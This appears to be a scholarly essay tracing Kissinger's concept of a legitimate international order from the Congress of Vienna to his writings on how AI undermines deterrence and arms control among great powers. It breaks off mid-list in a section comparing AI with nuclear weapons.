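# Kissinger's idea of a legitimate international order and its extension to AI

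## What Kissinger meant by a legitimate order in 1957

Henry Kissinger (1923–2023) was a German-born American scholar and diplomat whose family fled Nazi Germany in 1938. He earned a doctorate at Harvard in 1954, became a professor there, and later served as President Nixon's national security adviser from 1969 and as Secretary of State from 1973 to 1977 (Lishingman, *Henry Kissinger's Contribution to the Conception of International Relations*). He held that a stable order among states needs both a balance of power, a distribution of strength that stops any one state from subjugating the others, and rules that all the major powers accept. He called an order legitimate if all the major powers accept its structure.

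Kissinger set out his idea of a legitimate international order in *A World Restored* (1957) and revised it in *World Order* (2014). He co-wrote two later books on how artificial intelligence affects relations among great powers. He wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. *Genesis* (2024), written with Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, appeared after Kissinger's death.

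*A World Restored* began as a dissertation, *Peace, legitimacy, and the equilibrium* (1954), about Metternich and Castlereagh, the foreign ministers of Austria and Britain in the Napoleonic period. Many at Harvard thought this an odd subject for the nuclear age. According to the Classics of Strategy essay *Henry Kissinger, A World Restored*, Kissinger believed that nuclear weapons had left world politics unchanged and had only shown that governments still had to learn how to keep an order stable.

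### Sovereignty, the balance of power and the Congress of Vienna

A sovereign state has final authority over its own territory. States have no courts or police above them to end their quarrels, as people within a country do, so each state looks after its own safety and has to judge its neighbours by what they could do as well as what they say they intend.

The balance of power is the oldest remedy. When one state grows strong enough to threaten the rest, the others combine against it. The historian Leopold von Ranke, according to The New York Review of Books, said its purpose was to let many states unite to resist an "exorbitant" one. William III of England used it against Louis XIV of France. The states need not be equal in strength, as long as conquest doesn't look worth the risk.

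Napoleon's France came close to winning that bet. After his defeat, delegates met at the Congress of Vienna from September 1814 to June 1815 to redraw the map of Europe. More than 200 states, cities and associations had business there, but Klinger's *200 Years After the Congress of Vienna* explains that Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia made the decisions behind closed doors. *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017) describes how these four powers supplemented the territorial settlement with an alliance in November 1815 that provided for periodic meetings of the great powers, and in 1818 admitted France, their recent enemy, as a fifth member. Historians call this practice of joint management the Concert of Europe. Kissinger wanted to explain why no war involving all or most of the great powers broke out until 1914.

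### The definition

Kissinger writes on the opening pages of *A World Restored* that stability has usually come from "a generally accepted legitimacy" (the passage is reproduced in Killian's *Excerpts from A World Restored*). By legitimacy he means only an agreement among states about which arrangements are workable and which aims and methods are acceptable in foreign policy. All the major powers have to accept the framework, at least to the extent that none is dissatisfied enough to try to overturn it. Conflict continues in such an order, and even wars may happen, but the two sides fight in the name of the existing structure and present the peace that follows as a better version of it.

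This is a thin requirement. Small states do not count towards it, and neither does fairness: Kissinger warns the reader at once against confusing legitimacy with justice. Russia, Prussia and Austria kept Poland divided among themselves at Vienna, and the order was no less legitimate in his sense, because no major power was prepared to overturn it for the Poles. (By 2014 he was asking for more, namely that people accept an order as just.)

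In 1815, legitimacy had another meaning. For Metternich, it was a doctrine about the rights of established monarchs. According to Roads to the Great War (2017), a history site, Austria claimed a general right to intervene against unrest anywhere because it was an empire of many peoples in an age of nationalism, and Metternich presented the doctrine as supporting the balance of forces. In Kissinger's scheme, the doctrine is one principle that an order might adopt, not what makes the order legitimate. Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, points out that the negotiators at Vienna set aside many dynastic claims from before Napoleon. Britain disliked the general right of intervention but never left the settlement. The historian Paul Schroeder makes the same distinction in *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914*, separating the "Vienna system" of treaties and diplomatic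 practice from the "Metternich system" of absolutist rule at home. He finds that up to 1848 the treaties held while absolutism lost ground across much of western and central Europe.

Legitimacy in Kissinger's 1957 sense is separate from a government's standing with its own citizens. A popular government can be determined to overturn the international order, and an autocrat whose subjects are in revolt can be one of its main supporters, as the Russian tsar was. Lishingman defines legitimacy as other states' recognition of a ruler's authority at home, which describes diplomatic recognition well enough but not Kissinger's concept. Domestic principles do matter to Kissinger in one respect, because statesmen have to defend at home whatever they concede abroad. If a society regards its own principle of government as the only valid one for any society, its leaders will struggle to justify compromise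 with states that live by another, and relations with those states will come to rest on force.

### The argument

Put in steps, the reasoning of *A World Restored* is this:

1. Every state wants security, and every state feels some threat, because it lives among others that it does not control.
2. Absolute security would mean neutralising every possible opponent. Absolute security for one state is therefore absolute insecurity for all the rest.
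3. No major power will agree to absolute insecurity. A settlement that the powers accept, as opposed to one that a conqueror imposes, can give each of them only relative security, and each will find it somewhat unjust.
4. Such a settlement lasts if force deters those who would break it and a shared principle settles the claims that arise within it.

Kissinger's claim that every power must be a little dissatisfied is the most original part of his account and the most open to objection. He writes that if one power were totally satisfied, all the others would have to be totally dissatisfied. That follows only if nothing short of absolute security would totally satisfy a power, which Kissinger believes because he thinks a state that could have all its wishes would want a world with no foreign danger. But states can want less than that, and Slantchev reads 1815 as a case where the strongest did.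 Russia got most of what it wanted in Poland, and Britain kept its special interests off the agenda. On his account, the order held because these two were content and had more to lose than to gain by upsetting it, while France had to settle for much less than it wanted. Kissinger's idea of legitimacy is compatible with this uneven satisfaction, since he needs only the weaker claim that no power may be so satisfied that another major power has a grievance worth overturning the settlement for.

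Kissinger concludes that a state can get absolute security only by conquest. (*Genesis* raises the possibility that AI might offer another route.) He calls a state that insists on absolute security anyway a revolutionary power. Such a state differs from others in that "nothing can reassure it". Its fears may be sincere, and all states feel threatened, but it rejects the order itself, so no concession within the order would be enough. Diplomats still meet, but they no longer agree on what a reasonable demand would be, and they end up repeating their positions to influence countries that have not yet chosen a side.

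### Why force and principle need each other

A balance of forces alone limits how far an aggressor can get, but it does not stop anyone from trying. Statesmen also cannot calculate the balance exactly, because they do not know in advance who the aggressor will be and no country sees itself as merely a part of the balance. Most importantly, comparing two governments' strength does not show which has the better claim to a province. If they share no standard for deciding, every dispute becomes a test of strength, and Kissinger expects the result to be either war or an arms race.

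Principle alone fails too, because a state that relies entirely on shared rules depends on the goodwill of others and has no recourse when that goodwill runs out. If the powers also value avoiding war above every other aim, the one most willing to threaten war can extract whatever it wants.

The shared standard is what Kissinger calls a legitimizing principle, the accepted idea by which states judge competing claims. No major power will give up its minimum of security for such a principle, and he defines that minimum as the ability to conduct an independent foreign policy. But states settle marginal cases by the principle. His example is the Austro-Hungarian Empire, which he thinks broke up in 1919 less because of the war than because of the peace. The peacemakers had adopted the principle of national self-determination, and an empire of a dozen nationalities could not survive under it. In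 the eighteenth century, nobody would have thought a state needed a common language to have a right to exist.

Kissinger also distinguishes two kinds of equilibrium. A general equilibrium deters a general war by making it risky for any power or group of powers to impose its will on the rest. A particular equilibrium is the historical relation between certain powers, including the position each has come to expect towards the others. Smooth cooperation depends on this relation, so a settlement that balances overall strength can still fail if it disregards those expectations. In 1815, Britain would not have surrendered its maritime rights, or Austria its place in Germany, even if overall strength had been well balanced, because each regarded its claim as part of its identity.

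### France, Germany and the Sudetenland

France after 1815 is the successful case. The victors did not dismember it. They imposed somewhat harsher terms and an occupation after Napoleon's brief return, but ended the occupation in 1818. French governments then mostly behaved like members of the order. France waited for the other powers' approval before intervening in Spain in the early 1820s, and it sent troops into Belgium in 1831 and 1832 and then withdrew them.

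The hardest moment came in 1840, when France was backing Mehemet Ali, the ruler of Egypt, against his overlord the Ottoman sultan, and the other four powers signed a convention imposing their own terms without France. Slantchev writes that France mobilised close to half a million soldiers, but the king then refused to fight and forced out his chief minister, and by July 1841 the country was back in the Concert. This fits Kissinger's picture well, because the French were quarrelling about their rank within the order. Schroeder attributes their reaction mainly to wounded honour, and adds that Austria and Prussia helped them retreat without disgrace.

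A state that accepts an order is hard to distinguish from one that is only afraid to attack it, because both behave the same way while the threat holds. Slantchev thinks self-interest and credible threats explain the whole period, and he has some good evidence from the years when the threat weakened. Napoleon III set out to wreck the settlement by turning Russia's attention away from Europe, and after Russia lost the Crimean War (1853–56) and withdrew, he fought Austria in Italy in 1859. The duchy of Schleswig is a cleaner comparison. In 1848 Prussia backed a revolt there against Denmark but drew back when Russia, with British and French support, warned it off. In 1864 there was no Russian threat, and Prussia and Austria drove the Danes out.

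So fear did much to keep France within the settlement, and Kissinger never denied that it would have to. But then we cannot tell from France's case how much acceptance added. The five wars between great powers in the middle of the century are also hard to reconcile with his claim that the settlement lasted almost exactly a hundred years. He can reply that legitimate orders permit limited wars, but it is less clear that the war of 1859 was fought in the name of the existing structure.

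Kissinger's standard example of failure is Germany after the Treaty of Versailles. The victors of 1919 made what he calls a retrospective peace, which tries to make the enemy unable to fight again when it should try to make him unwilling to. Two versions of legitimacy then coexisted, the victors' arrangements and the claims of the defeated, and only force regulated relations between them. Slantchev, who disagrees with Kissinger about much else, similarly concludes that Versailles neither satisfied Germany nor deterred it.

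Germany is a weak test of the definition because Kissinger's definition already includes it as an example of a power too dissatisfied to accept the framework. German policy also varied while the treaty stayed much the same. In the mid-1920s Germany guaranteed its western frontier, joined the League of Nations and bargained over reparations, which looks a lot like seeking change within the order. The treaty gave Germany a grievance, but it took a particular government to turn that grievance into a revolutionary policy.

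That government's demand for the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia, is the most instructive of the three cases. In 1938 Hitler claimed the territory in the name of national self-determination, the principle the victors of the First World War had used to redraw the map. According to *A World Restored*, this appeal contributed to the indecision of the Western powers, who tried to create a truly legitimate order by granting Germany's just claims. At Munich that September, Britain and France agreed to the transfer. In March 1939 Hitler took Bohemia and Moravia, where most of the people were Czechs. Self-determination could not justify this, and Kissinger writes that it became clear only then that Hitler wanted dominion.

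Germany meant to destroy the order, and it weakened the will of those defending it by appealing to the order's own principle. It could do this because the terms of 1919 had departed from that principle to Germany's disadvantage. A theory that looked only at the balance of forces would miss this effect. Britain and France had other reasons to hesitate, including their unreadiness for war, and Kissinger does not say how much the appeal to justice influenced them.

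### Can anyone recognise a revolutionary power in advance?

If a revolutionary power is one that nothing can reassure, the only direct proof that a state is one is that repeated attempts to reassure it have failed. By the time enough attempts have failed to convince anyone, the concessions have already been made. The Munich agreement, for example, gave Germany the territory that held Czechoslovakia's border fortifications.

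Kissinger writes that powers used to a long calm assume the revolutionary state is exaggerating as a bargaining tactic and has specific complaints that limited concessions will meet. They therefore see people who warn otherwise as alarmists and those who advise adaptation as sane. Near the end of the book, in a passage that Classics of Strategy quotes, he compares the statesman to a hero of classical drama who has seen the future but "cannot validate its 'truth'".

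This is honest, but it leaves the concept open to a charge of circularity. Saying that the long peace held because the order was legitimate explains nothing if the evidence for its legitimacy is that no major power tried to overturn it. The same problem arises when someone calls a state revolutionary because appeasing it failed, and then says that appeasement failed because the state was revolutionary.

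The book gives two signs of a revolutionary power that can be recognized before the outcome is known. One is a doctrine that claims to be valid everywhere and tolerates no other. The other is a demand that would deprive another major power of its independent foreign policy. Neither is conclusive. The Soviet Union professed such a doctrine, and Kissinger probably had it in mind as the revolutionary power of his own day, yet as an official he pursued détente and arms limitation talks with it from 1969. Either the Soviet Union had changed by then, or states can do useful business with a revolutionary power. The book allows for "tactical" adjustments with such a state, but the more dealings we count as tactical, the less we can predict from calling a state revolutionary.

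Kissinger gives much less attention to the opposite mistake, in which rivals take a frightened state for a revolutionary one. They then withhold the concession that might have calmed it, and its angry response seems to confirm their judgment. It is reasonable to conclude that governments can only estimate beforehand how likely a state is to be a revolutionary power. The concept can be tested when it is used to forecast how a state will respond to a limited concession, but mostly cannot be when it is applied in hindsight.

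### Schroeder's objection

While the circularity objection concerns legitimacy, Schroeder attacked the other half of the theory, the balance of power. In 1992 he argued in the *American Historical Review* that historians were wrong to say the Vienna settlement rested on such a balance, and his chapter on the years 1815 to 1914 gives his reasons. Britain and Russia were stronger than the other three great powers and far less vulnerable. When the two worked together, as they did at major junctures up to 1848, they decided the outcome, and no combination of the others could have stopped them. Schroeder calls this a dual hegemony, British in the west and Russian in the east, which the others could tolerate because it was usually inactive and left them lesser spheres of their own.

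When a government did need restraining, the others usually pressed it as a group to uphold treaties and norms. He thinks governments went along with this because a generation of war had taught them that expansion did not bring security. He compares the powers' earlier politics to high-stakes poker, which Napoleon turned into Russian roulette, and their politics after 1815 to contract bridge.

Most specialists have moved somewhat towards him. Lascurettes reports that the great majority of scholars no longer find a pure balance-of-power reading tenable, and that the Concert's architects largely saw themselves as rejecting the old diplomacy. But in the same study he quotes a secret clause of the 1814 peace with France in which the allies agreed to regulate "a real and permanent Balance of Power in Europe". Schroeder answers such language by distinguishing a political "equilibrium" of rights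 and status from a "balance of power" proper. Kronenbitter objects that this distinction fits the usage of the time poorly and seems arbitrary. Gruner (1992), replying directly to Schroeder, describes the Vienna system as a reformed balance among several powers of different sizes, with built-in checks.

A defender of Kissinger can answer half of this criticism well, because the shared rules Schroeder describes are what Kissinger meant by legitimacy. Schroeder credits the peace to a consensus on its practical requirements and on the limits of competition, which is very nearly Kissinger's 1957 definition. In a 1956 article, *The Congress of Vienna*, Kissinger had already warned against crediting the settlement to diplomatic skill and a will to agree, arguing that diplomacy depends on the domestic structure of states and on their relative power.

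The distribution of strength is harder to defend. Kissinger's general equilibrium requires that any power or group would run a serious risk in trying to impose its will, even if the powers are unequal. Neither Britain nor Russia could have mastered Europe alone while the other opposed it. But in 1840 they acted together and imposed their will on France, with Austria and Prussia following. The best reply is that they were rivals in the Middle East and elsewhere, so nobody had to fear a permanent partnership, and that they imposed a settlement in the Levant, not a conquest of France.

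Even if that reply works, a disagreement about causes remains. In his closing chapter, Kissinger says the balance of power came first. It gave the powers relative security, so they came to accept the order and eventually took it for granted. Schroeder says acceptance came first, because governments had learned that war and expansion could not make them secure, and two very strong states were restrained enough for the others to live with them. If Schroeder is right, an order can be legitimate even when power is grossly unequal, provided the strongest states hold back. Kissinger would have called that depending on the goodwill of another sovereign state, which he thought no statesman should do.

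## How World Order (2014) changed the idea

Kissinger based his 1957 theory on Europe, whose statesmen came from a single aristocratic society and mostly spoke French to one another. In *World Order* (2014), he asked whether the theory could work among states with no such common background. He argued that every system of order rests on commonly accepted rules that limit what states may do and a balance of power that enforces restraint where those rules break down.

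He also distinguishes three levels of order. A world order is a region or civilisation's idea of just arrangements and of the distribution of power, which it thinks would suit the entire world. An international order applies such an idea in practice to a part of the globe large enough to affect the global balance of power. A regional order applies the same principles to a smaller area. By these definitions, the Vienna settlement was an international order. Several world orders can exist at once, because each is only an idea. When Kissinger says that no truly global "world order" has ever existed, he must therefore be using the phrase in a different sense, to mean an arrangement that covers the whole world.

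### Why Kissinger went back to Westphalia

He explains this absence partly by technology. For most of history, distant regions had no sustained contact and no way to measure their power against each other. Each took its own order as the model for humanity and regarded outsiders as barbarians. Chinese emperors claimed authority over "All Under Heaven" and ranked other peoples partly by their mastery of Chinese culture. Early Islam treated the lands of unbelievers as a "realm of war" that it would eventually absorb. Europe developed differently because the Thirty Years' War (1618–48), which killed nearly a quarter of Central Europe's population, left nobody strong enough to impose one faith.

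Three agreements signed in 1648, together known as the Peace of Westphalia, ended the Thirty Years' War. Kissinger traces the Westphalian system to these agreements. In this system, sovereign states stay out of each other's domestic affairs and check each other's ambitions through a balance of power. He admits that the terms differed little from those of other treaties of the time, and that the negotiators had no global system in mind. He values the rules because they were procedural. A state could join and keep its religion and form of government, since members only had to agree on the procedures. European empires later carried the system abroad, and colonised peoples used its principles to demand independence.

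Kissinger thinks these principles are the only generally recognised basis for order today. But because they are neutral, the system "gave no answer to the problem of how to generate legitimacy". States can agree not to interfere with each other and still have no reason to believe in the arrangement. In his modernised version, each society would keep its own values and acquire a second, shared culture of structures and legal rules. States would first establish order within their regions and then relate the regional orders to one another.

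The historian Walter McDougall (2014), in *Kissinger's World Order*, takes this to mean conceding some recognised spheres of influence to China, India and moderate Muslim states. Yet Kissinger also says that failure would lead to a world of spheres of influence, each testing its strength against the others. For some time, then, his first step would look much like the outcome he fears. The difference is whether the leaders of the regions accept common rules, and he does not explain what would lead them to accept any.

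### How orders break down

Kissinger writes that every international order eventually faces a redefinition of legitimacy or a major shift in the balance of power. The French Revolution redefined legitimacy. In November 1792 the French National Assembly promised help to any people that wished to recover its liberty, and ordered the decree translated into all languages. In December it issued a form letter with a blank for the name of the next people to be freed, and declared that France would treat those who chose to keep their prince as enemies. These decrees made every monarchy in Europe illegitimate, however peaceful its foreign policy, whereas Westphalian rules had treated a state's form of government as an internal matter.

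Germany shows what happens when an order cannot absorb a shift in power. Before 1871 Central Europe consisted of many competing states, and unification produced a country that could defeat any one of its neighbours. Its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, used overlapping and partly contradictory alliances to keep them from combining against it. Germany's security now required a genius in each generation, and Kissinger remarks that no society has ever managed to produce that. Bismarck's successors could not do what he had done, and Europe hardened into two blocs.

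That remark bears on whether diplomatic "masterstrokes" have "systemic effects", a question the political scientist Shiping Tang raises in the subtitle of *Kissinger's Quest for Legitimacy and Order* (2025). Tang critically examines Kissinger's writings on order and thinks that Europe's centuries of war and Kissinger's own experience of the rise of Nazi Germany naturally drew him to statesmen who restored stability. Bismarck's masterstrokes had systemic effects, but only he could run the system he left behind.

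China is Kissinger's current example of a shift in power. It joined institutions whose rules it did not help make, and he expects it to try to revise them. He cites a Harvard study in which ten of fifteen encounters between a rising power and an established one ended in war. The sample is small, and the proportion depends heavily on which rivalries one counts.

The two causes are harder to separate than Kissinger suggests. He classes China as a problem of power, but its complaint about who wrote the rules concerns legitimacy. His account of 1914 fits the two causes even less well. After German unification, he writes, "The bond of legitimacy had disappeared." Yet he also says that on the eve of the war "Legitimacy and power were in substantial balance", since no power saw the others' institutions as a basic threat and, apart from France's claim to Alsace-Lorraine, none wanted a neighbour's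 territory. If the second statement is right, an order with both components in fair condition collapsed within two weeks of Austria's ultimatum to Serbia. Kissinger blames military planning. Railways had made the speed of mobilisation decisive, so every general staff wanted to move before its rivals did, and diplomats working at their old pace lost control. This looks like a separate cause of breakdown, which he does not list.

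He also complains that the great powers have no effective way to consult each other. The UN Security Council is deadlocked on the most important issues. Officials preparing for the G20 and similar summits spend most of their time on schedules and formal agendas, and leaders attend with publicity in mind. McDougall reads this as a call for a steering committee like the Concert of Europe. The Concert succeeded after the Belgian revolution of 1830, when the powers met in London, recognised Belgium and jointly guaranteed its neutrality. But all of them preferred a neutral Belgium to a war over it. The Security Council may be deadlocked because its members disagree, in which case a better forum would help only a little.

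### From workable to just

In 1957 Kissinger warned against confusing legitimacy with justice, but in 2014 he wrote that a sustainable world order "must be accepted as just—not only by leaders, but also by citizens".

The foreign policy analyst Ali Wyne (2015), in *"World Order," by Henry Kissinger*, traces how the idea developed. In a 1968 essay, Kissinger still asked only for "an agreed concept of order". In *Diplomacy* (1994), he wrote that an order people do not consider just will be challenged sooner or later. Reviewing a biography of the American diplomat George Kennan in 2011, he added that without a commitment to the essential justice of existing arrangements, there would be constant challenges or a crusade to impose values. In *World Order*, he explicitly required that citizens, too, consider the order just.

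Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former director of policy planning at the US State Department, calls this an "apparent conversion" in The New Republic's *How to Fix America's Foreign Policy*. Wyne sees Kissinger as still a realist, responding to the spread of power from west to east and the growing importance of actors other than states.

Wyne's reading is the better one. Kissinger says that for an order to last, people must believe it is just, not that it must be just, and someone who cared nothing for justice could say the same. When he recommends morality in foreign policy, he usually gives this kind of reason, for example that power calculations without a moral dimension turn every disagreement into a test of strength. There are exceptions, such as his statement that "Order should not have priority over freedom", but he does not base his account of legitimacy on them.

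Kissinger therefore still distinguishes legitimacy from justice, but he has changed the kind of acceptance an order needs and how many people have to give it. He does not discuss a difficulty this creates. In 1957 he argued that every power would find a good settlement somewhat unjust, because none could have everything it wanted, so it is unclear how they could all now accept it as just. The most promising answer is that people can think a procedure fair and dislike its results, as the losers of an election often do. That would suit the procedural rules of Westphalia, but Kissinger does not make this argument.

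The history partly supports the revision. Kissinger dates the weakening of legitimacy in the Vienna order from the revolutions of 1848, when subjects rather than governments challenged it. But by then the settlement had lasted more than thirty years, though governments had not sought their subjects' consent. How strongly this history supports the revision depends largely on how long an order has to last to count as sustainable.

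Kissinger is also uneasy about the public, whose acceptance his idea of order requires. Much of his chapter on technology is about his fear that social media will make leaders follow the mood of the moment and leave them unable to make lonely decisions. If order needs public acceptance and public moods can now change within hours, order is harder to maintain than it was for Metternich, and Kissinger would probably agree.

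### Whose acceptance counts?

In *Kissinger*, the international lawyer Richard Falk (2015) objects that the Westphalian order always relied on hegemony, especially over the non-Western world. This objection is serious for the 1957 definition. If the major powers had agreed peacefully on how to divide Africa among themselves, their order would have been legitimate in Kissinger's sense, whatever Africans thought of it. The same applies to small states, as it did to Poland in 1815.

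Kissinger concedes that Europeans often neglected to apply sovereignty to their colonies, but answers that colonised peoples later used the principles of independence and non-interference to free themselves and protect their new states. This shows only that the principles proved useful to them, not that anyone had asked for their consent. *World Order* contains the material for a better answer. Kissinger observes that the superpowers put much of their military effort into nuclear weapons they could hardly use, and that weaker opponents could prolong a war until the stronger country's public gave up, as happened in Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan. People with no say in an order can make it too hard to maintain, so a realist has a reason to care whether they accept it, but only if they are able to resist.

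Slaughter wants a wider standard, one that requires a global order to be acceptable to the vast majority of people. She argues that traditional foreign policy experts see a world of states and should also see a world of people. She points out that the Westphalian treaties protected religious minorities from forced conversion, and concludes that sovereignty was a means of protecting people. She therefore supports the "responsibility to protect", a principle that UN members endorsed in 2005, under which responsibility passes to the international community when a government commits mass atrocities or cannot prevent them. According to Slaughter, Kissinger replies that humanitarian intervention could erode borders and merge civil wars with international ones.

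The main question is who speaks for citizens when they disagree with their government. In practice, a rule of non-interference leaves that to the government. Kissinger's 2014 requirement implies that the citizens' own view matters, but he gives no way to discover it in a country without free elections. The weakness of Slaughter's standard is that most of the world's people could accept an order that one dissatisfied major power then destroys. Stability therefore still requires the major powers to accept the order, even if she is right that their acceptance is not enough.

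An order may not need a balance of power. The political scientist John Ikenberry, whom Wyne quotes, says that a durable order needs one or several leading states that wield power, rules and institutions with some legitimacy, and practical benefits for the states that take part. An order led by one dominant state could meet these conditions. This is close to Schroeder's view of Vienna, where the weaker powers could accept two very strong ones.

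States may go along with an order because they benefit from it, whether or not they think it just. The American-led order after 1945 is the obvious example. Wyne notes that world output, adjusted for inflation, more than tripled between 1970 and 2010, and that global life expectancy rose by about six years between 1990 and 2013. But the Soviet Union balanced American power for most of the period after 1945, so the short period after its collapse in 1991 is a better test. No major power tried to overthrow the order in those years, which fits Ikenberry's account but also fits the simpler explanation that none was strong enough to try.

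Falk points out that Kissinger gives the United States the job of balancing several regions but never discusses what would restrain the United States. The criticism is fair, because Kissinger had always refused to treat another state's goodwill as security.

### Nuclear and cyber weapons

Kissinger writes that for most of history, the technology that made war possible also limited it, because armies could project only limited force over limited distances. Nuclear weapons removed that limit. Strategists tried to design a limited nuclear war, and Falk recalls that Kissinger first became known for a book defending the idea. Kissinger now says that all these efforts failed because either side could always escalate. That left deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening harm greater than any gain from it. Each superpower kept an arsenal that could survive a first strike and retaliate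 with unacceptable damage.

Kissinger finds this reasoning surreal, partly because neither side could know what the other would consider unacceptable. In 1957 he had expected that force without a shared principle would lead to war or an arms race, and the Cold War brought the arms race. But governments could still fit nuclear weapons into their strategies, because they could tell war from peace and each superpower could threaten the other with a comparable loss. He is less confident about newer nuclear states. India's and Pakistan's weapons are hard to protect against a short-range attack, which tempts each country to strike first.

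Cyber capabilities undermine deterrence. An attacker can be an individual with a laptop, acting almost anonymously, and the victim may not notice until the damage is done. Attacking is easier than defending, so governments have an incentive to build offensive tools. Retaliation in kind may be useless, because an attacker who wrecks a rich country's financial system may have no comparable system to hit. The victim must then decide whether to respond with physical force, and Kissinger finds no agreed way to judge how much would be proportionate.

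Kissinger may overstate how hard it is to identify an attacker. He says the 2007 attack that paralysed communications in Estonia for days came from Russia, and he calls Stuxnet, the malicious program that disrupted Iran's nuclear work, state-backed. In both of these examples, he is fairly sure which country or what kind of actor to suspect. But deterrence works only if attackers expect to be identified, and a government about to retaliate needs more than a plausible suspect.

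Secrecy is an obstacle to agreeing on limits, because states cannot write rules for capabilities without some shared understanding of what they are, and these capabilities are what states least want to disclose. Kissinger mentions that the United States asked China to stop stealing trade secrets through cyber intrusions, and he asks how much the United States would reveal about its own cyber intelligence. Disclosure is especially damaging here because a rival who learns of a weakness in its software can repair it. Secrecy weakens both components of order, since governments cannot calculate the balance of power and have no accepted rules to fall back on when they miscalculate. Kissinger expected a crisis if this continued, even if nobody intended one. He returns to the problem of hidden capabilities in his later work on AI.

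## The Age of AI and the problem of measuring a rival's strength

Kissinger's first essay on AI, *How the Enlightenment Ends* (The Atlantic, 2018), is about human thought and barely discusses relations among states. He feared that machines would reach conclusions they could not explain, and that people who relied on them would stop reasoning for themselves.

Kissinger turned to security a year later, with Schmidt and Huttenlocher, in The Atlantic's *The Metamorphosis*. A state whose AI has devised new weapons or tactics would lose its advantage by disclosing them in arms control talks, a difficulty Kissinger had already seen with cyber weapons in 2014. Every state therefore has a reason for secrecy, "which could mean absolute insecurity". In *A World Restored*, one state inflicted absolute insecurity on the rest by making itself perfectly safe. In *The Metamorphosis*, it can arise without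 conquest, because no government can tell what the others have.

### The argument in four steps

Huttenlocher, Schmidt and Kissinger (2021), in *The Age of AI*, develop this argument in a chapter on security and world order:

1. A balance of power lasts only if rivals can estimate each other's strength and reach roughly the same answer. The risk of war by miscalculation is greatest when they cannot.
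2. AI is hard to observe, easy to copy and quick to change.
3. Deterrence and arms control therefore work less well.
4. The leading AI powers should therefore agree on limits early, because in a crisis the technology would move faster than diplomats.

*The Age of AI* departs from Kissinger's older view by arguing that an equilibrium "relies first on a consensus regarding the constituent elements of power" and on the legitimate bounds of its use. In 1957 he thought the balance came first and acceptance grew out of it. In the 2021 book some agreement has to come first, because states cannot weigh power until they agree on what counts as power. This brings him a little closer to Schroeder. He also conceded in 1957 that statesmen never calculate the balance exactly, so AI can at most worsen an existing problem.

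The Age of AI contrasts AI with warheads, which are physical objects with known yields. A trained AI is software that its owner can copy and run on fairly small machines, and a rival cannot reliably confirm that it is absent. Even the builder of an AI weapon may not know how powerful it is, because its behaviour depends on what it learns and what it encounters in combat. The Age of AI also calls AI the first technology to combine civilian use, easy spread and great destructive potential. Railways carried both goods and soldiers but destroyed nothing themselves. Nuclear technology can destroy cities, but it needs complicated plants that governments can guard.

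The third step depends on two mechanisms, ignorance and speed. Ignorance matters because a threat deters only if the opponent can form some idea of the harm it would suffer. Speed matters because a government that fears a disabling digital attack may build a system that counterattacks automatically, and a rival who hears of it may build one too. *The Age of AI* compares the danger to a "flash crash" in the stock market, where trading algorithms occasionally make worse mistakes than any human trader. A state might also attack a rival that it suspects of building such a system, and if the attack succeeded, "there may be no way to know whether it was justified".

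Speed would be dangerous even if rivals could measure each other's strength perfectly. In 1914, Europe's general staffs knew a good deal about each other's armies and still raced to mobilise.

### How much does deterrence depend on measurement?

Nuclear deterrence could work despite great uncertainty about a rival's strength, although Gardels, in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, a review of the book, credits the absence of nuclear war to the certainty that the superpowers reached about each other's intentions and capacities. In 1962 the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) recalls that American intelligence agencies nevertheless estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans, even after a successful American first strike. President Kennedy did not need to know whether the true figure was half that.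 *The Age of AI* makes the same point when it notes that smaller nuclear powers built only enough weapons to devastate an attacker.

As long as both sides have nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike, the ability of a rival's AI to find or disable those weapons matters much more than its general capability. Schmidt has said that nuclear deterrence is "untested" in the age of AI, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The worry about whether these weapons would survive is narrower than the book's, but it is still serious, because a government that could track another's submarines would hide that ability very carefully.

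Ignorance of a rival's strength can also make governments cautious. In 2019 Kissinger and his two co-authors asked whether weapons of unknowable power would make war more or less likely, but did not answer. In 2021 they suggested that deterrence "will likely arise from complexity", because an AI-enabled attack could come by so many routes and the response could be so fast. A government that could not judge its rival might well hold back, but it might also strike out of fear. The third step is more convincing when applied to arms control, where each side has to know whether the other has kept its promise.

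### What the book asks of leaders

The chapter sets leaders six tasks. Some serve the balance of power and others serve legitimacy.

| Task | Mainly serves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of rival states talk regularly about the kinds of war they do not want to fight | Legitimacy | They are looking for agreement on methods |
| Nuclear powers return to the unsolved problems of nuclear strategy and cooperate to prevent catastrophe | Both | They need credible deterrents and a shared duty of restraint |
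| Cyber and AI powers define their doctrines and limits and look for points in common with their rivals | Both | Known doctrines make rivals easier to predict, and matching limits are shared rules |
| Nuclear states review their command and early-warning systems for cyber threats, accidents and unauthorised use | Balance | Each protects its own ability to retaliate and needs nobody's consent |
| Rivals find ways to gain time for decisions in a crisis and leave the final decision on advanced weapons to humans | Legitimacy | The rule works only if both sides follow it |
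| Major AI powers consider how to limit the spread of military AI, possibly backed by the threat of force | Balance | It preserves the position of the few states that are ahead |

The Age of AI does not require rivals to think their order just or take account of what their citizens think, though Kissinger had done both in 2014. It returns to his less demanding idea of legitimacy from 1957. It calls for shared values only among the United States and its allies, who are supposed to organise around them while talking to their rivals.

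Limiting the spread of military AI is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because a few powers will struggle to keep AI to themselves if it is as easy to copy as the second step claims. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) think attempts to "bottle up" the technology are unlikely to succeed, and they expect better results from agreements to prohibit particular military uses.

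### The nuclear comparison

The main lesson of Kissinger's 2023 essay with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, drawn from the Cold War, is that enemies racing to build the same weapon can still have common interests. Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep the bomb from other states. Each could also suffer if terrorists got the other's weapons, so they told each other how they guarded their arsenals. Once neither could attack without being destroyed itself, each learned to limit itself and to persuade the other to do the same. They agreed not to interfere with surveillance of each other's territory, and in 1972 they limited their missile defences so that neither would feel it had to strike first.

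Kissinger and Allison then list three differences between AI and nuclear weapons:

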